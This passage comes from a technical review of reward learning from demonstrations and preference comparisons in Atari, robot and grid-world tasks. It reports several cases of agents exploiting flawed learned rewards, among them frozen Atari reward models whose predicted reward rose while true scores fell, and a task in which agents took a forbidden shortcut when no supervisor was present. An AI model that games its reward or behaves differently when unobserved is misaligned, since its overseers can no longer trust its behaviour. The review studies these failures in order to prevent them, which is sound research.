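They also mask every score-related pixel, both in training and when the reward model evaluates the new agent. Otherwise the model could rank games by the displayed score and learn little about play. T-REX and D-REX had already masked the score and lives, along with other displays such as the car's race position in Enduro and the oxygen meter in Seaquest. Someone has to identify each of these displays in advance, and masking them can remove useful information, since running out of oxygen is fatal in Seaquest.

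With 10 demonstrations per game, the distance-rank method scored higher than D-REX on all six Atari games tested and beat the best demonstration on five. On Space Invaders, D-REX scored 806, the transformer with only the ranking loss scored 1,388, and the full method scored 1,641, so the transformer accounted for most of the gain. The method's lead over D-REX on Breakout, 262 to 234, means little because both scores had a spread of about 150. Both methods exploited a known loophole in Q*bert.

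### Correct rankings for the wrong reasons

A reward model can rank recordings correctly by relying on something that merely accompanies good play, like the lit torch in the maze. Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem, called *causal confusion*, on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They made recordings by adding noise to a trained policy, much as D-REX does, and used 52,326 correctly labelled comparisons per task. The reward models ranked 93% to 98% of unseen pairs correctly.

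| Task | Success with true reward | Success with learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding a person | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 97% | 1% |

The learned rewards gave higher totals to the failing agents than to the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards rather than the reinforcement learning. In the reaching task, fast movement coincided with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the agent learned to spin its arm much faster than in any data the reward model was trained on. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, and the model learned to reward moving it further back, even past the mouth and behind the head.

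Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved reaching but did not fix feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had used it wrongly. In tests with imperfect labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. These experiments used robots described by short lists of numbers, so the rates may not carry over to Atari. But the results make it doubtful that more rankings of the same kind would have fixed T-REX's reward for Pong. Game length is an obvious source of confusion on Atari, since better players usually last longer.

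Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, tried to detect such errors without seeing the true score. Their method, Bayesian REX, keeps many reward functions that fit the rankings instead of just one. A network learns to describe each observation with 64 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these. The method draws 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that make the rankings likely. To evaluate a policy, it totals each feature over the policy's games and applies every set of weights to the totals, which gives 200,000 estimates of the return. Their mean is the expected return, and their 5th percentile is a cautious estimate.

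The team used the same 12 demonstrations as T-REX. They compared ordinary partly trained agents with a policy that does nothing and, on Breakout, with an agent trained on the most probable reward.

| Game and policy | Mean estimate | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best ordinary agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |
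| Breakout, best ordinary agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 | 1,021 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Breakout, trained on learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 | 8,780 |

On Beam Rider, an idle policy earned about 0.001 per step on the mean estimate, compared with 0.019 for the ordinary agent, but it lasted 34 times as long, so its mean total was higher. Its low 5th percentile clearly marked it as suspect. On Breakout, the agent that played best had the lowest 5th percentile. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the rankings couldn't rule out that hitting the upper bricks was bad. A low 5th percentile can therefore indicate unfamiliar play, whether good or bad.

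The team then added one recording from each of these two Breakout policies, ranking the good agent's above the original 12 and the idle agent's below them. The 5th percentile rose to 289.1 for the good agent and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. Two extra judgements were enough here because they covered the behaviour missing from the original recordings.

Another test removed the effect of game length by using four human games of Beam Rider, each lasting 1,000 steps. In one, the player moved and fired convincingly while trying not to hit any enemies. Bayesian REX still ranked the four games correctly, so the learned reward evidently reflected something about how well the game was played as well as how long the player survived.

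### Paying for badly predicted transitions

Ranking needs games of different quality, or a way to make them. GIRIL, the method in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (Yu, Lyu and Tsang, 2020), uses only one recording per game of a trained program playing until it loses its first life. The recordings range from 562 steps on Seaquest to 1,875 on Beam Rider. On Space Invaders, the first life takes up 697 of the full game's 750 steps, so that recording is nearly a full game.

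GIRIL fits a generative model with two parts to the recording. An encoder looks at two consecutive states and infers the action between them. A decoder takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The method then fixes the model and trains an agent with the reward

r = λ × (predicted next state − actual next state)²

with the squared differences added up over all pixels. The constant λ sets the scale. The model generally predicts transitions like those in the recording well, so they pay little. Transitions unlike the recording tend to pay more, which encourages the agent to explore. This can raise the score if making progress in the game brings up new screens.

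In the table, "expert" means the program's average score over full games. CDIL is a comparison method that also rewards prediction errors but uses a simpler model fitted to the same recording.

| Game | One-life score | Expert | GIRIL | CDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 600 | 734 | 993 | 669 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 2,448 | 3,202 | 2,557 |
| Breakout | 305 | 346 | 427 | 369 |
| Q*bert | 8,150 | 13,442 | 42,706 | 30,071 |
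| Seaquest | 440 | 1,899 | 2,022 | 898 |
| Kung Fu Master | 6,500 | 23,489 | 23,544 | 17,292 |

GIRIL beat the expert on all six games and scored more than five times the one-life score on Q*bert. Behavioural cloning on the same recordings was close to random play on most of the games. These scores are averages over five training runs, which makes them more reliable than the best of three. But GIRIL's lead on Kung Fu Master was only 0.2%, and even a reward of +1 per step produced a large score on Q*bert in the D-REX experiments.

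GIRIL's advantage over the expert on all six games also depends on scaling the reward differently for Seaquest. For the other five games, Yu and colleagues divided the reward by a running estimate of its spread. With that scaling, GIRIL scored 732 on Seaquest, well below the expert. The reported 2,022 comes from the unscaled reward. With the same setting for every game, GIRIL beats the expert on five games with scaling and four without it.

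### What the one-life recording contributed

Yu and colleagues attribute the results to the demonstrator's intentions combined with better exploration. The reward formula clearly encourages exploration, but no part of it directly rewards the agent for acting like the demonstrator. The reward is also never negative, so it can favour survival in the same way as D-REX's.

Agents can learn to play some Atari games through curiosity alone. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with no demonstrations and no score. The agents' only reward was the error of a model predicting what would happen next. Unlike GIRIL's model, this one kept learning during play, so familiar events gradually stopped producing reward. The agents beat random play on 70% or 75% of the games, depending on how the model represented the screen. Random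 play is easy to beat, but in some games they scored about as well as agents trained on the real score.

A curious agent can score well on Breakout because breaking bricks earns points and also creates new patterns that are harder to predict. Losing all its lives brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent has a reason to keep playing. Burda and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent because a simple reward of +1 for staying alive could already produce high scores on Breakout. They suggest that game designers often put new things where they want players to go. On a few games, such as Atlantis, curiosity did worse than random play.

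GIRIL's ablations don't separate the recording's contribution from that of curiosity. CDIL uses the same kind of curiosity module as Burda and colleagues, but fits it to the one-life recording. It scored lower than GIRIL on all six games, which suggests that GIRIL's model is better but doesn't show whether either method needed the recording. Another ablation varied how much the inferred action affects the reward. The rewards behind the main results in the table don't use the inferred action, only the decoder and the agent's actual action, so the random sampling that Yu and colleagues credit with better exploration played no part in them.

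The most relevant ablation gave GIRIL one, five or ten full games. Its Breakout scores were 414, 384 and 415, and its Space Invaders scores were 1,074, 978 and 910. Ten times as much expert play brought no improvement. The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations: one life may already contain everything the model needs, or the reward may depend little on the expert's play.

The +1 agent from the D-REX experiments can be compared only roughly with GIRIL because the training set-ups differed. On Beam Rider it scored 5,584, well above GIRIL's 3,202, so survival could explain GIRIL's success there. Survival is a less likely explanation on Breakout, where the +1 agent scored 69 and GIRIL 427, or on Seaquest, where they scored 1 and 2,022. For those two games, the main alternative explanation is curiosity without a demonstration.

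A direct test would keep GIRIL's network, reward scaling and training time the same and change only the recording. It would compare the expert's first life with an equally long recording of random play, and would also include an untrained model, a +1 agent and a curiosity agent that learns only from its own play. Yu and colleagues report none of these controls. If random play worked as well as the expert's life, the expert would have added nothing. If the expert's recording worked better, the reason might be the expert's choice of moves, or just that the recording includes later parts of the game. A recording of a clumsy player who reaches the same stages would help separate these explanations.

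## Atari from demonstrations and human comparisons

T-REX and D-REX fit a reward model once and leave it unchanged while a new agent trains on it. The earlier *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) kept correcting the model throughout training. Its agent started with expert demonstrations, then trained on a reward fitted to comparisons of short clips of its own play. The agent never saw the game's score, yet it beat the demonstrator's average on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. But when new agents trained on the finished reward models, their scores collapsed in three of the nine games.

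### The training protocol

Six of the games came from the earlier work on comparisons by Christiano and colleagues. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents rarely do well in them without demonstrations. They blacked out the score on the screen and did not tell the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended. Training then went as follows:

1. A professional game tester records three to nine games.
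2. The agent trains on these recordings alone, learning to value the expert's action above every other action by a fixed margin.
3. The agent plays, and the researchers draw 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
4. An annotator marks the better clip in each pair or calls them equal. The researchers discard any pair that the annotator can't compare.
5. In some runs, a program also pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 comparisons without any human work.
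6. The reward model trains on the labels, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent then trains on the demonstrations again, this time with the model's rewards attached.
7. The agent trains for 100,000 steps on the model's reward, the annotator labels new pairs from that play, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. This cycle repeats 500 times.

The learning algorithm keeps the demonstrations in memory permanently, alongside the agent's recent play. Whenever it reuses an old step, it recalculates the reward with the current reward model, so it never learns from an outdated reward.

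The full schedule has 6,800 comparisons, and the team also tried 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Labelling slows from roughly 50 pairs per cycle at the start to about five at the end. Even the full schedule covers at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, less than 1%. A person would need about nine hours to label all 6,800 pairs. In most runs, the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points.

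The table gives the size of each set of demonstrations and three average scores. The "learned reward" agents had the full schedule of simulated labels plus the automatic ones from step 5. The last column shows results for the same learning algorithm trained on the game's real score.

| Game | Recorded games | Recorded steps | Expert | Learned reward | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4 | 38,665 | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
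| Breakout | 9 | 10,475 | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 5 | 42,058 | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 5 | 32,907 | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | 17,949 | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 3 | 17,719 | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 5 | 10,899 | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 5 | 75,472 | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 7 | 57,453 | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the real score worked better than training on the learned reward in seven of the nine games, so the learned reward was mostly useful where no score was available. It took little human effort, though, because people had to judge only a small part of the play.

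Seaquest shows one weakness of comparisons. The player steers a submarine that has to surface, but the agent never learned to. A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, so comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The reward model therefore gave too little reward for bringing divers to the surface relative to shooting enemies. The small penalty for ending a game didn't help, because an agent that stayed down had more time to shoot.

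### Where demonstrations helped and where they hurt

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Points are so rare in these games that often neither clip in a pair contains any, so the annotator has no basis for preferring one. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest set of labels outscored one with all 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

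Performance improved significantly with only 20% of the demonstration data, typically a single game, and half the data worked about as well as all of it. The demonstrations mainly helped by bringing the agent to parts of the game where comparisons were informative. The reward model learned mostly from the comparisons, so these results do not show that one game is enough to learn a reward from. When Ibarz and colleagues asked for extra labels on pairs of demonstration clips, hoping to cover more of the game, performance did not change.

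The agent's use of the demonstrations was also fragile. The team once masked the score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own play, and the agent's score fell to zero in the games where it depended on demonstrations.

In Enduro, demonstrations lowered scores because the expert was fairly weak. Agents trained without them reached about 1,600 points, compared with 1,200 for the demonstration-trained agents in the table and 641 for the expert. The algorithm kept pushing the agent to imitate the expert long after the agent had surpassed it. Gradually removing that pressure improved scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed it.

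Labelling demonstrations as better than the agent's play also had mixed effects. It helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, the agent did worse with comparisons that lacked these automatic labels than with pure imitation. But the labels hurt in Breakout, where a strong player tunnels through the wall so that the ball bounces behind it. The expert never did this, but the labels still trained the reward model to score the expert's style higher.

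### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model that had guided one agent to a good score described the game well. They took the model from the best run on each game, froze it so that it received no further labels, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. This should have been easier than the original run, since the new agent had a fully trained reward from its first step.

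The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training continued in these three games, the model's predicted reward rose sharply while the true score fell steeply. The agent had found and was repeating behaviour that the model rewarded too highly.

The team had also checked how well the models' rewards matched the real scores. With simulated labels, the match was generally good over 1,000 steps and rougher over 25. But this check used play by agents that had already trained successfully, so it couldn't reveal errors in situations those agents avoided. An agent can also exploit the rough match over short periods. If the model gives part of the reward for taking a jewel to an agent that merely approaches it, the agent can keep collecting that part by approaching and backing away. If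 no earlier agent did this, the labels include no examples that would discourage it.

The original agents also found exploits. Their scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. But once an agent spends much of its time on an exploit, clips of it appear in the next batch. The annotator marks them as worse than ordinary play, the refitted model lowers their reward, and the agent stops using the exploit. Near the end of training, a batch has about ten clips. If an exploit takes up half of the agent's time, at least one clip will almost certainly show it. If it takes up 5%, the chance is about 40%, so a rare exploit may last for a few cycles.

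A frozen reward model gets no such correction. The researchers could not easily have collected the right clips beforehand, because nobody knows which errors an agent will exploit until it finds them. The training clips therefore have to keep covering the agent's behavior as its policy changes.

Christiano and colleagues saw a simpler version of this problem in 2017. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The 2018 test is more worrying because its frozen models were trained on labels from an entire training run.

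McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes a finished reward model fail. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the original agents run better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward models ran worse. The better-trained agents had supplied mostly clips of good running, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the stages between clumsy and good running, which every new agent has to go through.

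Their second experiment used a small grid world with an inner and an outer room, where only the inner room gave a reward. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the data contained little information about the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes mistakenly assigned very high rewards to squares there. Some new agents then received almost no actual reward. Averaging five networks solved the problem because the networks tended to make different mistakes. The Atari team had used only one network per game, so averaging might have made their frozen models safer, although McKinney and colleagues warn that fixes that work in small tasks may not work in larger ones.

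McKinney and colleagues also argue that a method whose reward can't train a new agent has really learned a policy, with the reward model as a training aid, rather than a reward function. This distinction matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger learning algorithm, though perhaps not to someone who only needs one agent that plays well.

### When people do the labelling

Most of these results rely on simulated labels. The team also hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Human and simulated labels led to similar scores in most games, but human labels led to clearly worse scores in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and a better score only in Beamrider.

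In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward model could then reward the agent for dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant to encourage exploration but created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour, much like the bicycle that circled its starting point.

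Part of the explanation may be that people don't judge clips the way the formula assumes. Suppose one clip ends with the agent beside a key and the other ends in an empty corridor. Neither earns any points, but most people would prefer the first because the key is now within reach. Their preference in effect reflects a potential, meaning how promising the agent's position is, but a model that adds up the rewards within each clip treats it as a reward. The model therefore has to assign some reward to the steps near the key, and an agent can collect that reward by staying there.

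*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's choices between clips depend on the situations in which the clips start and end, separately from the reward collected in between. With the first batch of data, rewards learned under the usual assumption that people compare clips by total reward led to worse results than random moves. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people label clips instead of changing the formula that models their choices. Teaching people to judge clips by a particular rule brought their choices much closer to it, and rewording the question sometimes helped too. But when people had to apply their training to a new task, the effect disappeared for one of the rules, possibly because the work was tiring.

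Random mistakes and delays probably contributed as well. The human annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Simulated errors at those rates made little difference in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Human labels arrived only about every six hours, or every 12 cycles, while the program labelled clips after each cycle. An agent trained on human labels could therefore exploit an error in the learned reward for over a million steps before anyone corrected it.

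Human shaping can also work well. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, Enduro agents trained on human labels outscored agents trained by the same algorithm on the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, but the human raters rewarded any progress towards passing one. Human labels also beat simulated ones for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the researchers asked raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

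### Frozen and updated rewards since 2018

Later work supports the main finding that a reward model needs new labels when the agent moves beyond the model's training data. It also shows that some frozen reward models work well, though most of this evidence comes from robots and other simulators, not Atari.

Updating the reward model during training remains common. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does so in six simulated robot tasks, using labels on clips from the agent's ongoing training. In traffic control, *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2026) gets its comparisons from a language model and recalculates every stored reward after each update, for the same reason as the Atari team. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) trains a reward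 model alongside an agent in the dungeon game NetHack and matches earlier results without a large dataset collected in advance. Researchers also still combine demonstrations with comparisons, as *TREND* (2025) does for robot tasks with many wrong labels.

Less feedback during training can reduce performance. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) tested a standard method on a set of simulated robot tasks, normally giving it 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps. Its success rate fell below 60% when the comparisons came every 20,000 steps or when each batch contained only five. Both changes also reduced the total number of labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the timing alone matters. The paper's own method, which adds a learned correction to an initial reward, also struggled with small batches when that initial reward came from demonstrations, because the demonstrations gave too little guidance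 in unexplored areas.

Some evidence from games suggests that a reward model can remain useful after the labels stop. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback from 50 people who rated agents during play in Bowling, a treasure hunt, and hide-and-seek. People's standards drifted, so similar behaviour received very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen therefore compared only moments within the same five seconds and fitted a reward model to those comparisons. After 5 or 10 minutes of human feedback, the agents trained for another 15 or 50 minutes with the learned reward. A reward that combined all 50 people's judgements beat an expert-designed dense reward in the treasure hunt and in hide-and-seek.

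This test is easier than the Atari one. The agents continued from where the feedback ended, so they started in situations that people had just judged. The experiment also had no group that kept receiving human feedback, and such a group might have done even better.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, did train new agents from scratch. They began with a flawed handwritten reward and learned a correction to it:

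repaired reward = handwritten reward + correction

In one task, the handwritten reward increased with average traffic speed, so the agent's cars blocked a motorway entrance to keep others out. Each round used simulated labels to rank the current agent's behaviour against that of a reference policy, which didn't have to be good. The training method kept its correction to the handwritten reward small wherever that reward already ranked the two behaviours correctly.

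New agents trained on the repaired rewards were near-optimal in traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. This is probably in part because the handwritten reward still gives sensible scores in many situations that no comparison covers, where a network trained from scratch could output almost anything. But the insulin agent deteriorated when it trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that rewards learned from scratch could be unstable despite continual updates, with performance swinging or declining as more labels arrived.

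Updating the reward model can even do harm if the new labels are wrong. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used seven small tasks in which the observed reward has a loophole, such as a hidden button that gives a robot arm 50 points. They trained a reward model on observed rewards rather than comparisons, using early data that showed little or no sign of the loophole, and then froze it. An updated model would have learned to reward exploiting the loophole. In five of the seven tasks, agents trained on the frozen model did as well as agents trained on the true reward.

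In another task, the agent lost points for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor was present. The supervisor was always present in the early data but absent half the time later. With the frozen model, nine of the ten agents did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. The Ant robot was one of the five successful tasks, but in one of its ten runs the agent exploited errors in the frozen model. The predicted reward rose far above any return the agent could have earned while its true performance collapsed, as in Hero and Private Eye.

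## Games with changing levels and demonstrations of only a few

An Atari game begins in nearly the same way every time, so a recording of one game shows much of what the next player will see. Many other games, including NetHack, use *procedural generation*, in which a program builds each level from rules and random choices, so a player seldom sees the same level twice. *DiscoGen* (2026) notes that training on many such levels helps an agent learn skills that carry over to new ones. Researchers check this by testing agents on levels held back from training. In the Procgen games, for example, *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) used 200 levels for training and tested agents on others.

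When levels change, the main difficulty for a reward learned from demonstrations is that the demonstrations cover so few of them. Twenty recordings show at most twenty levels, but the reward has to score play on all the others too. Rewards that fit the recorded levels equally well may score play differently elsewhere, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that some inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods choose among them arbitrarily. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) found that existing imitation algorithms overfitted significantly to the setting of the demonstrations. Standard remedies helped agents ignore some changes in appearance, but were not enough when a new setting called for different behaviour.

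### Recognising the level instead of the skill

*Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) explains why adversarial IRL (AIRL) fails when levels vary and the expert demonstrates only a few. Suppose each level of a game has 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, which makes 60 combinations. The expert demonstrates three of them, and the agent trains on random levels. If the discriminator labels a game "expert" only when its object and enemy counts match a demonstrated level, it is right about every expert recording and about 95% of the agent's games, without using any information about the moves. The resulting reward depends on which level the agent gets, so the agent can't learn to play from it.

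On a fixed Atari game, an overfitted discriminator has to rely on accidental details of the recordings. When levels change and the demonstrations cover only a few, it can identify a demonstration by its level alone. More demonstrations make this cue less reliable, but a game with many levels may need far more than anyone can record.

Sestini and colleagues' method, DE-AIRL, restricts the agent instead:

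1. Draw a small, fixed set of levels and record one expert game on each.
2. Run AIRL with the agent playing only on those levels. The expert's and the agent's games now have the same layouts, so the discriminator has to look at behaviour.
3. Train a new agent on the learned reward, this time on the full range of levels.

The third step works only if the reward also makes sense on unseen levels. The method therefore uses the version of AIRL with a potential-based term. This term can account for how promising a position is, which depends on the level's layout. Ideally, the rest of the reward then reflects only what is good on any level, such as standing on the goal.

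The team also made three changes to stabilise training. The first two, rescaling the reward and giving the discriminator a larger pool of agent play, came largely from the Atari work of Tucker and colleagues, and both improved results on most tasks. The third made every game equally long by repeating its last step, which removed any incentive to end a game early. To limit overfitting further, the team took the final reward from an earlier point in training instead of the end.

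The tests used two simple games. In MiniGrid's MultiRoom task, the agent has 30 steps to cross two or three rooms on a 15-by-15 grid, and it earns a point for every step it spends on the goal. DeepCrawl is a dungeon game on a 10-by-10 grid, with three tasks of 20 steps each: collecting red potions but no other items, reaching a target through a maze, and attacking an enemy only from a distance. The experts were agents trained on the true reward. Scores in the table are true rewards on the full range of levels.

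| Task | Demonstrations | DE-AIRL | GAIL | GAIL, 100 demonstrations | AIRL on all levels, 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 40 | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 | Near expert |
| Potions | 20 | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 | Similar to DE-AIRL |
| Maze | 20 | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 | Similar to DE-AIRL |
| Ranged attack | 20 | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 | Worse than DE-AIRL |

DE-AIRL came close to the expert on all four tasks, and needed only ten demonstrations for the ranged attack. AIRL trained on the full range of levels failed on every task with 100 demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations on MultiRoom, the error of AIRL's discriminator quickly fell to almost zero, as one would expect if the discriminator was recognising levels.

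The comparison with GAIL, a related adversarial method, is less fair. GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward, so its agent trained only on the demonstrated levels before being tested on new ones, while the DE-AIRL agent practised on the full range. Some of DE-AIRL's lead may come from that practice, although a learned reward is meant to let an agent practise on new levels without a score.

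With demonstrations of 30 levels on MultiRoom, the agent played well on those levels but the learned reward was no use on others, while 40 levels were enough. Sestini and colleagues have no way to work out the right number in advance. They could see the difference between 30 and 40 because they measured it with the true reward, which someone who needs a learned reward usually doesn't have. The grids are also much simpler than video because each square holds a code for what is there, so the network doesn't have to find objects among pixels.

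### Judging a reward by what it teaches

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute poor generalisation to the maximum-entropy objective that AIRL and many other methods share. That objective raises the reward along the demonstrations and lowers it elsewhere. An agent can use this reward to reproduce the expert's route, but if it starts far from that route, the reward is uniformly low and doesn't show it which way to move.

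Their alternative judges a reward by the policy it produces. Let θ be the policy's adjustable numbers and ψ the reward's. Each round has two parts:

θ′ = θ + α × (the change in θ that most increases the return under reward ψ)

loss = average over expert moves of (π_θ′(s) − a)²

The agent plays, and its policy takes one step of size α towards a higher learned reward. The method then compares the updated policy's action π_θ′(s) with the expert's action a in each recorded state, and adjusts ψ to reduce the difference. Suppose the expert moves 1.0 to the right and the updated policy moves 0.6, for a loss of 0.16. If a slightly higher reward near the goal would have led the policy to move 0.7, the loss would have been 0.09, so training raises the reward there. Because the policy update uses states from the agent's own exploration, the reward must also favour the right actions in those states.

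The first test had four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square, one from each corner. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward along the four routes, while BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward that measured distance to the centre. New agents then trained on each reward from starting positions not in the demonstrations. After five million steps, their average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, though AIRL's results varied widely. With 15 million steps, AIRL's agents reached 0.08. AIRL's reward had the goal in roughly the right place but gave agents so little guidance that they took much longer to find it.

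BC-IRL's advantage was less clear when there was an obstacle. With 100 demonstrations, its figure was 0.79, with a large spread, against 0.83 for an exact maximum-entropy method. A handwritten reward for getting closer to the goal worked better than BC-IRL's reward, but one given only for reaching the goal failed.

A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations used targets within a cube 20 centimetres across. The hardest version of the test drew targets from a cube 55 centimetres across, about 21 times the volume.

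| Method | Success on the hardest test |
|---|---|
| BC-IRL, new agent trained on the reward | 76% |
| BC-IRL, original policy | 48% |
| AIRL, new agent trained on the reward | 34% |
| AIRL, original policy | 38% |
| GAIL, original policy | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning | 35% |

Training in the new setting helped only when the reward was still reliable there. Training with AIRL's reward did no better than reusing the old policy.

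Szot and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. On the hardest test, BC-IRL succeeded 69% of the time with 5 demonstrations, 56% with 25, 70% with 50 and 76% with 100. Spreads of 12 to 19 points make it hard to see a trend. All the demonstrations had targets in the same small cube, so 95 more added little coverage, which makes the lack of a clear trend less surprising. None of these tasks is a game, and none requires the agent to understand a new level layout. BC-IRL also needs a learning algorithm that lets it calculate how the reward affects the policy update, which rules out some common algorithms.

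### Borrowing from related tasks

If demonstrations of one task are scarce, recordings of similar tasks may fill some of the gaps. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, combine 2 to 25 demonstrations of a target task with 200 of each of several related tasks. The agent can practise only the target task. Their reward has two parts:

reward = d(s,a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The discriminator d takes a demonstration and a move as input and estimates whether an expert at that task would make the move. Expert moves from the same task serve as correct training examples, while expert moves from other tasks and the agent's own moves serve as incorrect ones. The discriminator can thus learn from the related tasks how a demonstration relates to good play in general.

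The second part of the reward guides an agent back when it strays from expert play. The function p estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Training fixes p at 0 for expert states and pushes it up everywhere else, but penalises any state whose p exceeds that of the next state by more than 0.001. A state ten steps from expert play should therefore get about 0.01. With λ = 100, each step back towards expert play adds 0.1 to the reward and each step away subtracts 0.1. Apart from discounting, this part is a potential-based reward, so an agent gains nothing from it by leaving expert play and returning, though the discriminator's part could still reward such a detour.

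Across nine simulated tasks, agents succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. On each task, this was compared with the best of nine other methods, and the average margin was 24.7 percentage points, although the intervals were wide on some tasks. The other method with the highest average, 40.7%, was a form of behavioural cloning that also used the related tasks. GAIL averaged 35.9% and a multi-task version of AIRL 26.1%. With so few demonstrations, copying the expert's actions worked better than most of the learned rewards. One of the weakest methods, at 14.6%, trained a similar multi-task discriminator beforehand and never updated it. Agents learned to exploit its errors, as they did with the frozen Atari rewards.

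The method needed both parts of the reward. Without the related tasks, performance on most tasks tested fell to about what the guidance term achieved alone. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, the method no longer clearly outperformed simpler ones.

These results come from moving through a maze, stacking blocks and manipulating objects with a robot arm. The maze has random starting positions but a fixed layout. Liu and Zhang use MiniGrid only to illustrate the two parts of the reward in an empty room, so we don't yet know whether the method can handle games with new levels. The method also requires hundreds of previously recorded games from suitable related tasks.

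### Having a language model write the reward

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) takes the outside knowledge from a language model, which writes the reward as a short computer program. The model first writes several candidate programs based on some expert and random play. A search then improves them over up to 100 rounds. In each round, the model revises a program using states that the program scored wrongly. The search keeps the programs that best separate expert states from the others by AIRL's measure. If necessary, an agent can train on the best program and supply new examples of bad play.

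The game test was BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions and changing layouts. GRACE had eight expert games per task. Only the last state of each game counted as a good example, since the game ends when the agent succeeds. GAIL had 2,000 because it almost always failed with eight. The table shows success rates for agents trained on the game's own sparse reward and on each learned reward.

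| Task | Game's reward | GAIL, 2,000 games | GRACE, 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door by location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
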